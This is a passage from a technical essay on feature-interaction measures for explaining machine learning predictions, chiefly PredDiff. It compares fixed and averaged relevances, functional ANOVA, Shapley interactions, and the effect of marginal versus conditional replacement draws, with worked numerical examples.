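The remainder is positive when one group can substitute for the other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of a model that returns 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average prediction with both replaced is 3/4, so the joint relevance is 1/4. Both individual relevances are zero, so the remainder is also 1/4. Blücher and colleagues say that including interaction effects resolves the apparent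 paradox. It does for an analyst who computes the remainder for this pair, but the two individual scores are still zero.

If one measurement is missing from a patient's record, its fixed relevance gives the expected change in the prediction from losing that measurement alone, including its effect through any interaction. Fixed relevances are less useful to an analyst who wants to divide a total into shares, because they can add up to more than the total, as 15 and 14 do when the total is 17.

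The remainder also depends on where the draws are centred. Suppose the model and the observed input stay the same, but y' and z' have means of 1. Then the joint relevance is 17 − 4 = 13, the individual relevances are 10 and 7, and the remainder is −4. In 2021 Blücher and colleagues gave a rule that covers both results, using the opposite sign from the remainder. If the interacting part of f is a product of a function of (x, y) and a function of (x, z), and the draws are independent given x, then the interaction effect is the relevance of one factor times the relevance of the other. Here the factors 2y and z have relevances of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the effect is +4. With means of zero, the relevances are 6 and 2, so the effect is +12. If either factor equals its average under replacement, the interaction effect is zero, however large the product's coefficient in the model.

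### Null, symmetry and linearity properties

The 2021 and 2022 versions have three further properties for regression models:

- Null: if f does not use Z, the remainder is zero. Replacing Z changes nothing, so R_fix(Z) = 0 and the joint relevance equals R_fix(Y).
- Symmetry: swapping the names of the two groups does not change the remainder. There is no direction in which Y acts on Z.
- Linearity: the remainder of af₁ + bf₂ is a times the remainder of f₁ plus b times the remainder of f₂.

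Linearity and the no-interaction property together imply that adding any function of (x, y) or of (x, z) to a model leaves its remainder unchanged. Linearity also implies that the remainder of an average of models is the average of their remainders. For example, a random forest for regression predicts with the mean of many decision trees, so its remainder is the mean of the trees' remainders, and any tree that splits on features from only one of the groups has a remainder of zero.

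Linearity explains a result that Blücher and colleagues found unintuitive. They computed the remainders of AND (both inputs are 1), OR (at least one is 1) and XOR (exactly one is 1) for two binary inputs, with all four combinations equally likely. At every input, the three remainders were the same up to a constant factor. This is because AND is yz, OR is y + z − yz, and XOR is y + z − 2yz. The terms y and z drop out, leaving multiples of yz in the ratio 1 : −1 : −2. When both inputs are 1, for example, the remainders are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Blücher and colleagues take this as a warning against judging a measure by what seems intuitively right for a simple function. It also means that an analyst cannot distinguish XOR from a scaled AND by the remainder alone, and needs the individual relevances as well.

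### Estimating the remainder from draws

The analyst can estimate all the terms from a single set of draws:

1. Query the model once at the observed input to get f(x, y, z).
2. Draw N pairs (y', z') from the replacement distribution, given x.
3. For each pair, query f(x, y', z'). Then put the observed z back and query f(x, y', z). Then put the observed y back instead and query f(x, y, z').
4. Average each kind of prediction over the N pairs and insert the three averages into the formula for the remainder.

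This takes 3N + 1 queries, or 601 for N = 200 draws, compared with N + 1 for a single relevance. It yields both individual relevances, the joint relevance, and the remainder.

Blücher and colleagues say that reusing the draws significantly reduces the numerical noise. The noise falls because each pair of draws gives a complete four-corner difference, in which any additive part of the model cancels before averaging. How much this helps depends on the size of that part. For f = 10y + 10z + 2yz at y = 3 and z = 2, using independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard error of the remainder is about 0.75 with 100 shared pairs. It is about 2.6 with fresh draws for each of the three averages and the same number of queries.

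Sharing draws doesn't always reduce the noise, though. For −2y − 3z + 2yz, shared draws still give 0.75, but fresh draws give only 0.55. In this model the additive part partly offsets the product when one group is fixed, so the separate averages already have little noise. Sharing is still the safer default, because an analyst who doesn't know the model can't rely on this offset, and because only shared draws make the remainder of an additive model exactly zero. If she resamples the outputs to get an error bar, it will reflect the cancellation only if she keeps the three predictions from each pair together.

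Because computers round numbers, the remainder can be slightly nonzero even for an additive model. Goda addresses this problem for a related estimator that also shares its draws, and suggests testing whether the estimate is large relative to its standard error. For an additive function, both are close to zero and their ratio is unstable, so he sets a small minimum for the standard error.

The number of queries needed for one pair of groups does not depend on how many features the groups contain, and the total rises in proportion to the number of pairs. This is the linear scaling that Blücher and colleagues claim for their measure. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. In their 2022 experiment with handwritten digits, they divided each image into about 50 patches and used 600 draws. At three queries per draw, testing one patch against the 49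 others takes about 88,000 queries, and testing all 1,225 pairs takes about 2.2 million. With marginal draws, the analyst can keep one list of replacement values for each patch, so that the predictions with only that patch replaced are the same in every pair and can be reused. This reduces the 88,000 queries to about 59,000.

Blücher and colleagues recommend grouping features into meaningful units and testing only selected pairs. For the digits, they chose the patch with the highest relevance in each image and measured its interactions with the rest. Selecting pairs by relevance can miss interactions between groups that can substitute for each other. In the example where either of two inputs is enough, each has an individual relevance of zero when both are 1, so an analyst using this method would have no reason to test the pair.

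## Averaging over the other group instead

Both fixed individual relevances in the product example, 15 and 14, include the 12 points that come from 2yz. An analyst who doesn't want this overlap can average Z out of the model before she measures Y. In place of f, she uses a model that returns E[f(x, y, z')], the average of f over the draws of z', and takes the relevance of Y in that model. Doing the same for Z gives the two averaged individual relevances:

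R_avg(Y) = E[f(x, y, z')] − E[f(x, y', z')]

R_avg(Z) = E[f(x, y', z)] − E[f(x, y', z')]

The joint relevance does not change, because it already replaces both groups. Subtracting the averaged individual relevances from it gives the averaged remainder. Throughout this section, the analyst uses product replacement, drawing y' and z' independently of each other at the observed x. The identities below can fail if the draws are linked.

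The averaged remainder also has the no-interaction property. If f = g + h, averaging over Z turns h into a constant at this x. The constant cancels, so R_avg(Y) is the relevance of Y in g, as R_fix(Y) is.

### The same number with opposite signs

Let D be the average four-corner difference between the observed values and the draws:

D = f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z)] − E[f(x, y, z')] + E[f(x, y', z')]

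The averaged remainder is

R(Y, Z) − R_avg(Y) − R_avg(Z)

= {f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z')]} − {E[f(x, y, z')] − E[f(x, y', z')]} − {E[f(x, y', z)] − E[f(x, y', z')]}

The average with both groups replaced appears once with a minus and twice with a plus, so one plus survives and the expression equals D. The fixed remainder consists of the same four terms with every sign reversed, so it equals −D. The two individual relevances of Y also differ by D:

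R_fix(Y) − R_avg(Y) = {f(x, y, z) − E[f(x, y', z)]} − {E[f(x, y, z')] − E[f(x, y', z')]} = D

The same holds for Z. The joint relevance therefore splits in two ways:

R(Y, Z) = R_avg(Y) + R_avg(Z) + D

R(Y, Z) = R_fix(Y) + R_fix(Z) − D

Switching from averaging to fixing adds D to each individual relevance and reverses the sign of the remainder without changing its size. The choice therefore doesn't affect a ranking of pairs of groups by the size of their interaction, though it may change a ranking of groups by individual relevance.

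For f = y + z + 2yz at y = 3 and z = 2, with zero-mean draws, averaging over Z reduces the model to y because both z' and 2yz' average to zero. The averaged relevance is therefore 3 for Y and 2 for Z, so the split is 17 = 3 + 2 + 12. Adding 12 to both individual relevances recovers 17 = 15 + 14 − 12.

The sign flips because a term's relevance is its value at the observed input minus its average over the draws. In the anchored decomposition, the interaction term is zero at the observed input and averages D over the draws, so its relevance is −D. In the decomposition behind the averaged version, the interaction term is D at the observed input and averages zero over the draws, so its relevance is D.

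Averaging over the other group needs no extra queries. One pair (y', z') per query is enough to estimate the average with both groups replaced, without a separate average over z' for every draw of y'. The 3N + 1 queries for the fixed remainder are therefore enough to estimate all four terms of D. However, averaged relevances can be noisier. In the product example, with 100 pairs of draws of variance 1, the standard error of R_avg(Y) is about 0.64 for a value of 3, while that of R_fix(Y) is 0.5 for a value of 15.

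### The OR function at all four inputs

For OR (at least one input is 1), with independent inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average prediction is 3/4. It rises to 1 if one input is known to be 1, and falls to 1/2 if one is known to be 0. These values determine every relevance:

| y, z | Prediction | Joint relevance | Fixed: Y | Fixed: Z | Fixed remainder | Averaged: Y | Averaged: Z | Averaged remainder (D) |
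|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −3/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

At (1, 0), the fixed relevance of z is zero because y = 1 already determines the result. Its averaged relevance is −1/4 because z = 0 makes a result of 1 less likely when y is unknown.

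The averaged remainder is −1/4 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the inputs' contributions overlap at (1, 1) and reinforce each other at (0, 0). At (1, 1), each input alone raises the average prediction by 1/4, and both together also raise it by only 1/4. At (0, 0), each input alone lowers the average prediction by 1/4, and both together lower it by 3/4. An analyst has to compare the sign of the remainder with the signs of the individual relevances to tell overlap from reinforcement.

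In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) objected to removing one feature at a time because it can produce results like the two fixed relevances of zero in the last row. The answer to 1 OR 1 can still be determined when either value is hidden, so removing one at a time makes both seem irrelevant. Kononenko was criticizing his own earlier work, since he had co-authored the 2008 method.

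Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead start from the average prediction when no values are known and measure how far it moves as values become known. They give every combination of unknown values equal weight, which amounts to product replacement with uniform draws. For 1 OR 1, knowing either value alone, or both, raises the average from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. They assign 1/4 to each value and −1/4 to the interaction, which are the averaged numbers in the last row of the table. They then divide the interaction equally, leaving each value with 1/8. In general, the final score is R_avg + D/2, halfway between the averaged and the fixed relevance.

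In their 2021 reply, Blücher and colleagues subtracted the interaction from each fixed relevance and called the result a residual relevance. For the OR function, the residual relevances are positive for every 1 and negative for every 0. Their 2021 interaction has the opposite sign from the fixed remainder, so it equals D. Subtracting D from a fixed relevance gives the averaged relevance, so they answered the objection with averaged relevances, even though they had chosen to hold the other group fixed.

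The reply works for two inputs, but it is unfair to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Both PredDiff papers say they wrongly concluded that neither input is relevant, when they had presented this conclusion as the older method's error. With more than two features, the residual relevance can also differ from the averaged relevance, because the 2021 formula subtracts a feature's interaction with every other feature. For f = abc, with independent features that average zero and are all observed at 1, the fixed relevance of a is 1. Its interactions with b and with c are also 1 each, so the residual is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The averaged relevance of a, with b and c both averaged out, is 0.

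A fixed relevance of zero at (1, 1) is correct if the question is what losing one input would change. Suppose a hospital alarm goes off when at least one of two blood markers is high, and both are high. Losing either result would leave the alarm on, but that doesn't mean the hospital could do without both.

Averaging can also miss a feature's influence, as it does for the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. At (1, 0) the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 1/2 whether an observer knows nothing, only y or only z. Both averaged relevances are therefore zero, and the remainder is 1/2. The averaged relevances are also zero at the other three inputs, where the remainder is 1/2 if the prediction is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. Anyone who looked only at the averaged individual relevances would conclude that neither input ever matters, even though the fixed relevances at (1,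 0) are 1/2 each. The OR example is therefore a reason not to report individual relevances alone, rather than a reason to average.

### Losing a group, or knowing it first

Adding the averaged relevance of one group to the fixed relevance of the other gives the joint relevance exactly:

R(Y, Z) = R_avg(Y) + R_fix(Z)

This sum tracks the average prediction as each group becomes known. A group's averaged relevance is its gain when it becomes known first, and its fixed relevance is its gain when it becomes known last. In the product example, the average prediction with both groups unknown is 0. Learning that y = 3 raises it to 3, the averaged relevance of Y. Learning that z = 2 then raises it to 17, a gain of 14, which is the fixed relevance of Z. If z comes first, the prediction goes from 0 to 2 and then to 17, with gains of 2 and 15. In both orders, the 12 points from the product go to the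 group that becomes known last.

The fixed relevance of blood pressure therefore suits a doctor who has to discard a faulty reading but still knows the patient's age. A doctor who knows the age but hasn't measured the blood pressure yet can use the averaged relevance of age, which measures how far the age has moved the prediction from its average. She can compute it without a blood pressure reading because R_avg(Y) does not depend on z.

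The 2022 paper by Blücher and colleagues includes both versions for regression models, under names that a reader has to translate:

- The raw main effect is the fixed individual relevance. It includes every joint effect with Z at the observed z.
- The raw joint effect is the fixed remainder, −D.
- The shielded main effect is the joint relevance minus the fixed relevance of the other group. Under product replacement, it equals the averaged individual relevance.
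- The shielded joint effect is the raw joint effect with its sign reversed, so it equals D under product replacement. This is also the quantity that Shapley interaction indices and the H-statistic build on.

The main effect can include contributions from terms that combine the two groups, although the word "shielded" suggests otherwise. One of the test functions in the 2022 paper includes the terms 3b + 2 sgn(a)|b|, where sgn(a) is 1 for positive a and −1 for negative a. Suppose a and b are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so |b| averages about 0.80. At b = 2, the fixed relevance of b from these terms is 8.4 if a is positive and 3.6 if a is negative. A plot of this relevance against b therefore has two branches. The averaged relevance of b is 6 in both cases because sgn(a) averages zero, and the plot becomes the straight line 3b.

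For the same terms, the averaged relevance of a is 1.6 when a is positive and −1.6 when a is negative, so it jumps at zero. Blücher and colleagues call this jump spurious, but they also correctly explain it as the part of the interaction term that belongs to a alone. Since |b| is never negative, a positive a raises the prediction whatever b is, and an averaged relevance should include this effect. Only the part that changes with b, 2 sgn(a)(|b| − 0.80), counts as interaction.

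*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's pure effect as its influence when all other features are absent, and its full effect as its influence when they are present. It classifies PredDiff as a full effect. If Y and Z together contain all the features, the averaged relevance is a pure effect and the fixed relevance is a full effect. Otherwise, the averaged relevance lies between a pure and a full effect, because the analyst removes Z but keeps X at its observed values. It then excludes the interaction between Y and Z but includes interactions between Y and X.

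### The reasons for holding the other group fixed

One reason for fixing, given by Blücher and colleagues in 2021, is that it is closer to the definition of relevance. R_fix(Y) equals the ordinary relevance of Y if both draw y' from the same distribution. An analyst can then reuse ordinary relevances already computed in the interaction formula, which is convenient and keeps the terminology consistent. But this favors fixing only if ordinary relevance is the right measure of an individual contribution, and the OR objection is a reason to doubt that it is.

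In 2022 Blücher and colleagues gave three reasons for anchoring the decomposition at the observed input. They illustrate the effect of other anchors with f = ay + az + byz, where the replacement values for both features are independent and average zero. Let the anchor be (c_y, c_z). The individual term for Y keeps Z at c_z, so its relevance is

f(y, c_z) − E[f(y', c_z)] = (ay + ac_z + byc_z) − ac_z = y(a + bc_z)

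By the same calculation, the relevance of the term for Z is z(a + bc_y). The joint relevance is ay + az + byz, so the remainder is

b(yz − yc_z − zc_y)

The paper prints the same remainder, but swaps the two individual relevances. For the running example, where a = 1, b = 2, y = 3 and z = 2, the corrected formulas give these values for three anchors:

| Anchor (c_y, c_z) | Relevance of the term for Y | Relevance of the term for Z | Remainder |
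|---|---|---|---|
| Observed input (3, 2) | 15 | 14 | −12 |
| Halfway point (1.5, 1) | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Means (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 12 |

All three rows add up to 17, and for an additive model the remainder would be zero with any anchor. But at the halfway point the remainder is also zero for this model, even though it multiplies y and z, because each group gets half of the 12 points. So the no-interaction property and completeness together do not rule out a bad choice of anchor.

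One of the three reasons is a more exact version of the 2021 argument. If the distribution of y' does not depend on z, the individual relevance should equal the ordinary relevance of Y, but it generally doesn't with anchors other than the observed input. In the table, only the observed input gives the ordinary relevances of 15 and 14.

Another reason is that using a different anchor requires querying the model at mixtures such as f(x, y, c_z), which combine the observed y with an arbitrary value of Z. Such combinations may not appear in the training data. This is a good argument against an arbitrary anchor, but it does not favour fixing over averaging. Both remainders consist of the same four averages and so require the same queries, which means that any unrealistic inputs affect both equally.

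Blücher and colleagues also argue that no other point is a natural choice. Choosing one would mean imposing an extra condition on the sample or the data set and probably running an optimization to satisfy it. The mean is the obvious alternative and requires no optimization, but the mean of a binary feature such as sex is usually a value that no patient has, and the OR function is not defined at 1/2.

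Averaging uses no anchor, so the lack of a better anchor is no argument against it. The mean anchor and averaging agree in the table only because the model is so simple. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* proves that they agree for independent features if f is multilinear, that is, a straight line in each feature when the others stay fixed. They differ for f = y²z². At y = z = 2, with independent draws of mean 0 and variance 1, the joint relevance is 15. Anchoring at the mean assigns all 15 points to the remainder, because the model returns 0 whenever either feature is 0. Averaging splits the 15 points into 3 + 3 + 9, and fixing splits them into 12 + 12 − 9.

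Of these arguments, only the closeness to ordinary relevance distinguishes fixing from averaging. It is a good reason to choose fixing when an analyst wants to know what would happen if one group became unknown. But each fixed relevance already contains the interaction, so it is a poor reason when the analyst wants separate contributions for the two groups and a third number for their interaction.

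### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians have long used averages to separate the effects of single inputs from their interactions. Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, writes a function as a constant plus main effects of single inputs plus interactions. With X fixed at x, and Y and Z as the two inputs, it gives

f(x, y, z) = f₀ + f_Y(y) + f_Z(z) + f_YZ(y, z)

where

- f₀ = E[f(x, y', z')] is the average prediction with both groups unknown.
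- f_Y(y) = E[f(x, y, z')] − f₀ is the averaged individual relevance of Y.
- f_Z(z) = E[f(x, y', z)] − f₀ is the averaged individual relevance of Z.
- f_YZ(y, z) is what remains, which is D.

For independent inputs, this decomposition has properties that the fixed version lacks. The interaction term averages zero over Y at every z, and over Z at every y. It is therefore uncorrelated with any function of Y alone or Z alone. The two main effects are also uncorrelated, because they depend on independent inputs. As a result, the variance of the prediction splits into a share for each term:

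Var(f) = Var(f_Y) + Var(f_Z) + Var(f_YZ)

For the OR function, the prediction has a variance of 3/16. Each of the three terms is 1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1/16, and the interaction accounts for a third of the total. The two fixed individual relevances have a variance of 1/8 each, and the fixed remainder has a variance of 1/16. These variances sum to 5/16, more than the variance of the prediction, because all three quantities contain D.

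Since D is uncorrelated with every function of a single group, f₀ + f_Y + f_Z is also the additive function with the smallest mean squared error from f. The averaged remainder is the actual prediction minus the prediction of this best additive approximation. For OR, the approximation gives 1/4 at (0, 0), 3/4 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 5/4 at (1, 1), so it misses every value by 1/4. Anchoring at (1, 1) gives a different additive approximation, which returns 1 everywhere. It is right at three inputs and wrong by 1 at (0, 0), so its mean squared error is 1/4 instead of 1/16. An analyst who only cares about changing one group at a time from the observed input would still prefer the anchored approximation, since it makes no error on those inputs.

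The main effects are free of the interaction only in this averaged sense, and they depend on the replacement distribution. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* works out the terms for a linear function of two features plus a multiple of their product. If the features are independent, each feature's main effect includes a part of the product term that is proportional to the other feature's mean. Suppose that y' and z' in the running example have means of 1 instead of 0. Averaging over Z gives y a slope of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so its averaged relevance is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6. Z's averaged relevance is 3, and D is 4, so the joint relevance is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. The averaged relevance of y measures how much y = 3 raises the prediction on average over the values of Z, but it does not isolate the term y in the formula.

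Blücher and colleagues mention functional ANOVA in a footnote as an alternative to the anchored decomposition, but reject it because it would require many high-dimensional integrals and correlated features complicate it further. The amount of computation is a serious objection to decomposing a whole model into a term for every subset of its features. It is a much weaker objection for two groups at one observed input, where the analyst needs only three averages, which the 2022 method estimates anyway. The shielded effects in the same paper are functional ANOVA terms whenever the analyst uses product replacement.

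Averaging over the other inputs takes a lot of computation when the goal is a model's complete main-effect curves and pair surfaces, as in Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*. For a black box with d inputs, every point on a curve is an average over the other d − 1 inputs, and every point on a surface is an average over the other d − 2. Cheon and colleagues build their model from units that add up one curve per input and pass the sum through another curve, so each average reduces to a one-dimensional calculation. On 35 regression tasks, the main effects and pair interactions explained a median of 99.2% of the variance of the fitted model's predictions. This suggests that higher-order interactions are often small in such models, though it does not show the same for neural networks or other black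 boxes. Cheon and colleagues average over independent inputs, and note that the terms can become correlated on real data, so their shares of the variance need not add up to one.

### Choosing cases where the two versions agree

Because R_fix(Y) and R_avg(Y) differ by D, an analyst can also look for sets of cases in which D is small and the choice between them hardly matters. Herbinger and colleagues do this for pure and full effects. Their example is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ has a mean of zero and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Under marginal draws, the pure effect of x₁ is zero in every case. Its full effect is 3x₁x₂, which at x₁ = 2 is 6 when x₂ = 1 and −6 when x₂ = −1. If the analyst splits the data by x₂ and draws replacement values only from the same half, both effects are 3x₁ when x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ = −1.

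Their algorithm searches for such splits. For a gradient boosting model that predicts hourly bike rentals, a single split reduced the disagreement between the pure and full effects to 30% of its original size on held-out data. Three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, reduced it to 4%. One split separated working days from other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon otherwise.

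The drawback of this agreement is that each relevance now compares a case only with others in its region. For a rental count on a working day, the analyst no longer learns how much it matters that it was a working day. Herbinger and colleagues also note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. A smooth interaction such as 2yz has no natural place to split, and making D small everywhere could take so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

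## When the two groups are statistically dependent

Age and blood pressure rise together in most groups of patients, so an analyst who replaces one has to decide whether the new value should depend on the other. With product replacement, she draws the new value without regard to the other, and an additive model has a remainder of zero whether she fixes the other group or averages it out. If she instead draws an age that is likely for the patient's blood pressure, the same model can appear to have a large interaction.

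### One additive model, four calculations

Suppose the model is f = y + z, with no other features. Y and Z are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and their correlation is 0.8. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then each make up 45% of the data, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each make up 5%. The average of Y is 0 over all cases, but 0.8 among the cases with z = 1.

At (1, 1) the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0 whether the analyst draws y' and z' jointly or independently, so the joint relevance is 2.

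She can calculate the individual relevance of Y in four ways:

- Fix z = 1 and draw y' ignoring z. The average of y' + 1 is 1, so the relevance is 2 − 1 = 1.
- Fix z = 1 and draw y' given z. The average is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so the relevance is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.
- Average Z out, drawing z' ignoring y. The reduced model is y + 0 = y, so the relevance is 1 − 0 = 1.
- Average Z out, drawing z' given y. The reduced model is y + 0.8y = 1.8y, so the relevance is 1.8 − 0 = 1.8.

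The relevance of Z is the same as that of Y in each case.

| Other group | Draws | Relevance of Y | Relevance of Z | Joint relevance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ignoring the other group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed | given the other group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Averaged | ignoring the other group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Averaged | given the other group | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.6 |

The model only adds its inputs, so both nonzero remainders come from the data. When the analyst fixes z = 1 and draws y' given z, most draws are y' = 1 and the prediction barely changes. When she averages Z out given y, the relevance of Y also includes the information about z contained in y = 1.

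*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) contains a continuous version of this example. For x₁ + x₂ with normally distributed features and correlation ρ, SHAP with conditional averages gives the main effects (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂ and the interaction −ρ(x₁ + x₂). Setting ρ = 0.8 and both features to 1 gives the 1.8, 1.8 and −1.6 in the last row. With marginal averages, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, and there is no interaction.

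### The same-distribution rule

For a general additive model f = g(x, y) + h(x, z), let E_joint be the average over the draws behind the joint relevance, and E_Y and E_Z the averages over the draws behind the two fixed individual relevances. The observed values of g and h cancel, which leaves

Remainder = {E_Y[g(x, y')] − E_joint[g(x, y')]} + {E_Z[h(x, z')] − E_joint[h(x, z')]}

The difference in the first pair of braces is zero for every g only if y' has the same distribution in both averages, and the difference in the second pair is zero for every h only if z' has the same distribution in both. In the example, drawing y' given z = 1 makes the first difference 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The second is also 0.8, so the remainder is 1.6.

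Averaging adds the condition that z' must have the same distribution at every value of y. Otherwise, the part h does not cancel when the analyst compares the reduced model at the observed y with its average over y' to get R_avg(Y). If she draws z' given y, the relevance of Y also contains E[h | x, y] − E[h | x], the amount by which knowing y changes the expected value of h.

In both versions, each group must be drawn from the same distribution given x in every term. Y and Z don't have to be independent in the data, and y' and z' may be dependent within the joint draw. The analyst can condition on x, for example by drawing ages typical of people with this patient's sex and lab values, but she can't also condition the age on the blood pressure.

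The PredDiff interaction measure follows this rule because Blücher and colleagues draw each group given x alone. An analyst who inserts ordinary relevances to save queries breaks the rule, because ordinary relevances also condition each group on the other. The two values of 0.2 in the table are ordinary relevances. As the correlation approaches 1, these relevances approach zero, and the whole joint relevance of 2 appears as an interaction.

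The rule also provides a check on the claim in the 2021 paper that fixing and averaging both preserve the no-interaction property. For fixing, Blücher and colleagues draw y' from p(y | x), so the claim is correct. For averaging, their formula integrates f over p(z | x, y), which draws z' given y. For an additive model, the remainder is then

−{E[g | x, z] − E[g | x]} − {E[h | x, y] − E[h | x]}

This is zero if Y and Z are independent given x. Otherwise it is nonzero for some additive models, such as y + z in the example, where it is −1.6. The claim about averaging is therefore false for dependent groups. This conclusion follows from the printed formula and is not a published finding. Replacing p(z | x, y) with p(z | x) would correct the formula. The error doesn't affect the adopted measure, because that measure uses fixing.

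### A shift when the model is not additive

For a non-additive model, the joint relevance also depends on whether the analyst draws y' and z' together or independently. Let E_J f be the average prediction when she draws them together from p(Y, Z | x), and E_P f the average under product replacement, when she draws them independently from p(Y | x) and p(Z | x). The fixed and averaged individual relevances are the same in both cases, as long as she draws each group ignoring the other. The joint relevance, however, changes from f(x, y, z) − E_P f to f(x, y, z) − E_J f. Both remainders therefore change by the same amount:

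Shift = E_P f − E_J f

With D as the average four-corner difference under product replacement, this gives

Fixed remainder = −D + shift

Averaged remainder = D + shift

The two remainders now add up to twice the shift instead of zero, so they are no longer exact opposites.

The model f = yz, with the same data as before, shows how large the effect can be. When the analyst draws y and z together, their product is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, so the model's average is 0.8. Under independent draws, the average is 0. The shift is therefore −0.8, and both averaged individual relevances are zero.

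| Input | Draws for the joint relevance | Joint relevance | Each fixed relevance | Fixed remainder | Averaged remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | independent | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | together | 0.2 | 1 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | independent | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | together | −1.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

With independent draws, the fixed and averaged remainders both have size 1 at the common input (1, 1) and at the rare input (1, −1). With joint draws, the fixed remainder is nine times as large at the common input as at the rare one, and the averaged remainder is nine times as large at the rare input. The choice between fixing and averaging can therefore change a ranking of interactions by size, which it can't do with independent draws.

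The shift doesn't depend on the observed y and z, so it is the same for all cases with the same x. It is zero for every additive model, so it cannot create a false interaction there. In other models, it can hide a real interaction. For example, when a model only multiplies its inputs, the fixed remainder at (1, −1) is 1 minus the correlation, which approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1.

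If the analyst draws the pair together, the shielded main effect from the 2022 paper equals the averaged relevance plus the shift. In the first "together" row, this effect is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

An analyst can remove the shift by exchanging values between draws. She draws two pairs given x, (y₁, z₁) and (y₂, z₂), and queries the model at (y₁, z₂) and (y₂, z₁). Each group keeps its distribution given x, but the two groups are now independent given x. Blücher and colleagues propose this procedure for classifiers, where dependence causes further problems, but it also works for regression. They concede that the exchanged pairs are slightly less realistic.

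The better choice of joint relevance depends on its purpose. If both measurements are missing from a patient's record, the relevance from realistic pairs describes the expected change in the prediction. For f = yz at (1, 1), it is only 0.2 because a realistic replacement pair usually also has yz = 1. Product replacement is preferable if the interaction effect should describe how f combines its inputs, because the shift depends on the data as well as the model.

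### Shapley interactions with conditional and marginal averages

Shapley interaction indices use the same four averages as the averaged remainder, but for single features and over many sets of known features. Blücher and colleagues (2022) examined one such index for an additive model in which X is also a single feature. There are then two cases to evaluate, depending on whether the analyst knows x.

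If she knows x and uses conditional averages, the interaction is

{E[g | x] − E[g | x, z]} + {E[h | x] − E[h | x, y]}

This is the same expression as for averaging over draws conditional on the other group, so in the example it is again −1.6. Each difference compares a feature's distribution conditional on the other feature with its marginal distribution.

If x is unknown, there are further differences, such as between the distribution of X given y alone and its distribution given both y and z. Suppose the effect of age in a model depends on kidney function, which is unknown. Blood pressure gives some information about kidney function, so learning the blood pressure changes the expected effect of age. Conditional averages can therefore produce an interaction between age and blood pressure, even if the two are independent among patients with the same kidney function and the model is additive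 between them.

With marginal averages, an unknown feature has the same distribution whatever the analyst knows about the others, so every difference is zero and the interaction is too. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the Shapley index can satisfy the no-interaction property in regression only with marginal averages. PredDiff can condition on x because it treats X as known in all four terms.

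Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, give a matching proof. They write v(A) for the expected prediction when an analyst knows only the features in the set A, after subtracting a constant so that the overall average is zero. For f = g(A) + h(B), where A and B are separate sets that together contain all the features, they add the two values:

v(A) + v(B) = E[g | A] + E[h | A] + E[g | B] + E[h | B]

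The proof then drops the conditions from E[h | A] and E[g | B], turning them into the overall averages of h and g, which sum to zero. The remaining terms, g + h at the observed values, equal v(A and B together), so v is additive whenever f is.

With marginal averages this step is always valid, because setting the inputs in A doesn't change the distribution of the inputs in B. With conditional averages, Xu and colleagues have to assume that the features are independent. In the example, E[h | A] is 0.8 instead of 0, so v(A) and v(B) are each 1.8. They add up to 3.6, but the value for both groups together is 2.

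This matters for their method, iSHAP, which divides features into groups whose members interact and gives each group a single score. It tests every pair of features for a nonzero interaction and puts two features in the same group only if a chain of interacting pairs connects them. Xu and colleagues allow either marginal or conditional sampling. With conditional sampling and enough draws, the test would find an interaction of 1.6 between Y and Z in f = y + z, and iSHAP could then group the two features even though the model only adds them together.

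### Implausible inputs or dependence reported as interaction

Researchers have disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional draws since before these interaction measures were introduced. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once treated marginal averages as an easy approximation of conditional ones, but others later argued that marginal averages are better in principle. Their reason was that, with marginal averages, a feature the model doesn't use always has a Shapley value of zero. With conditional averages, such a feature can get a nonzero value if it is correlated with one the model does use. The paper mainly uses conditional averages.

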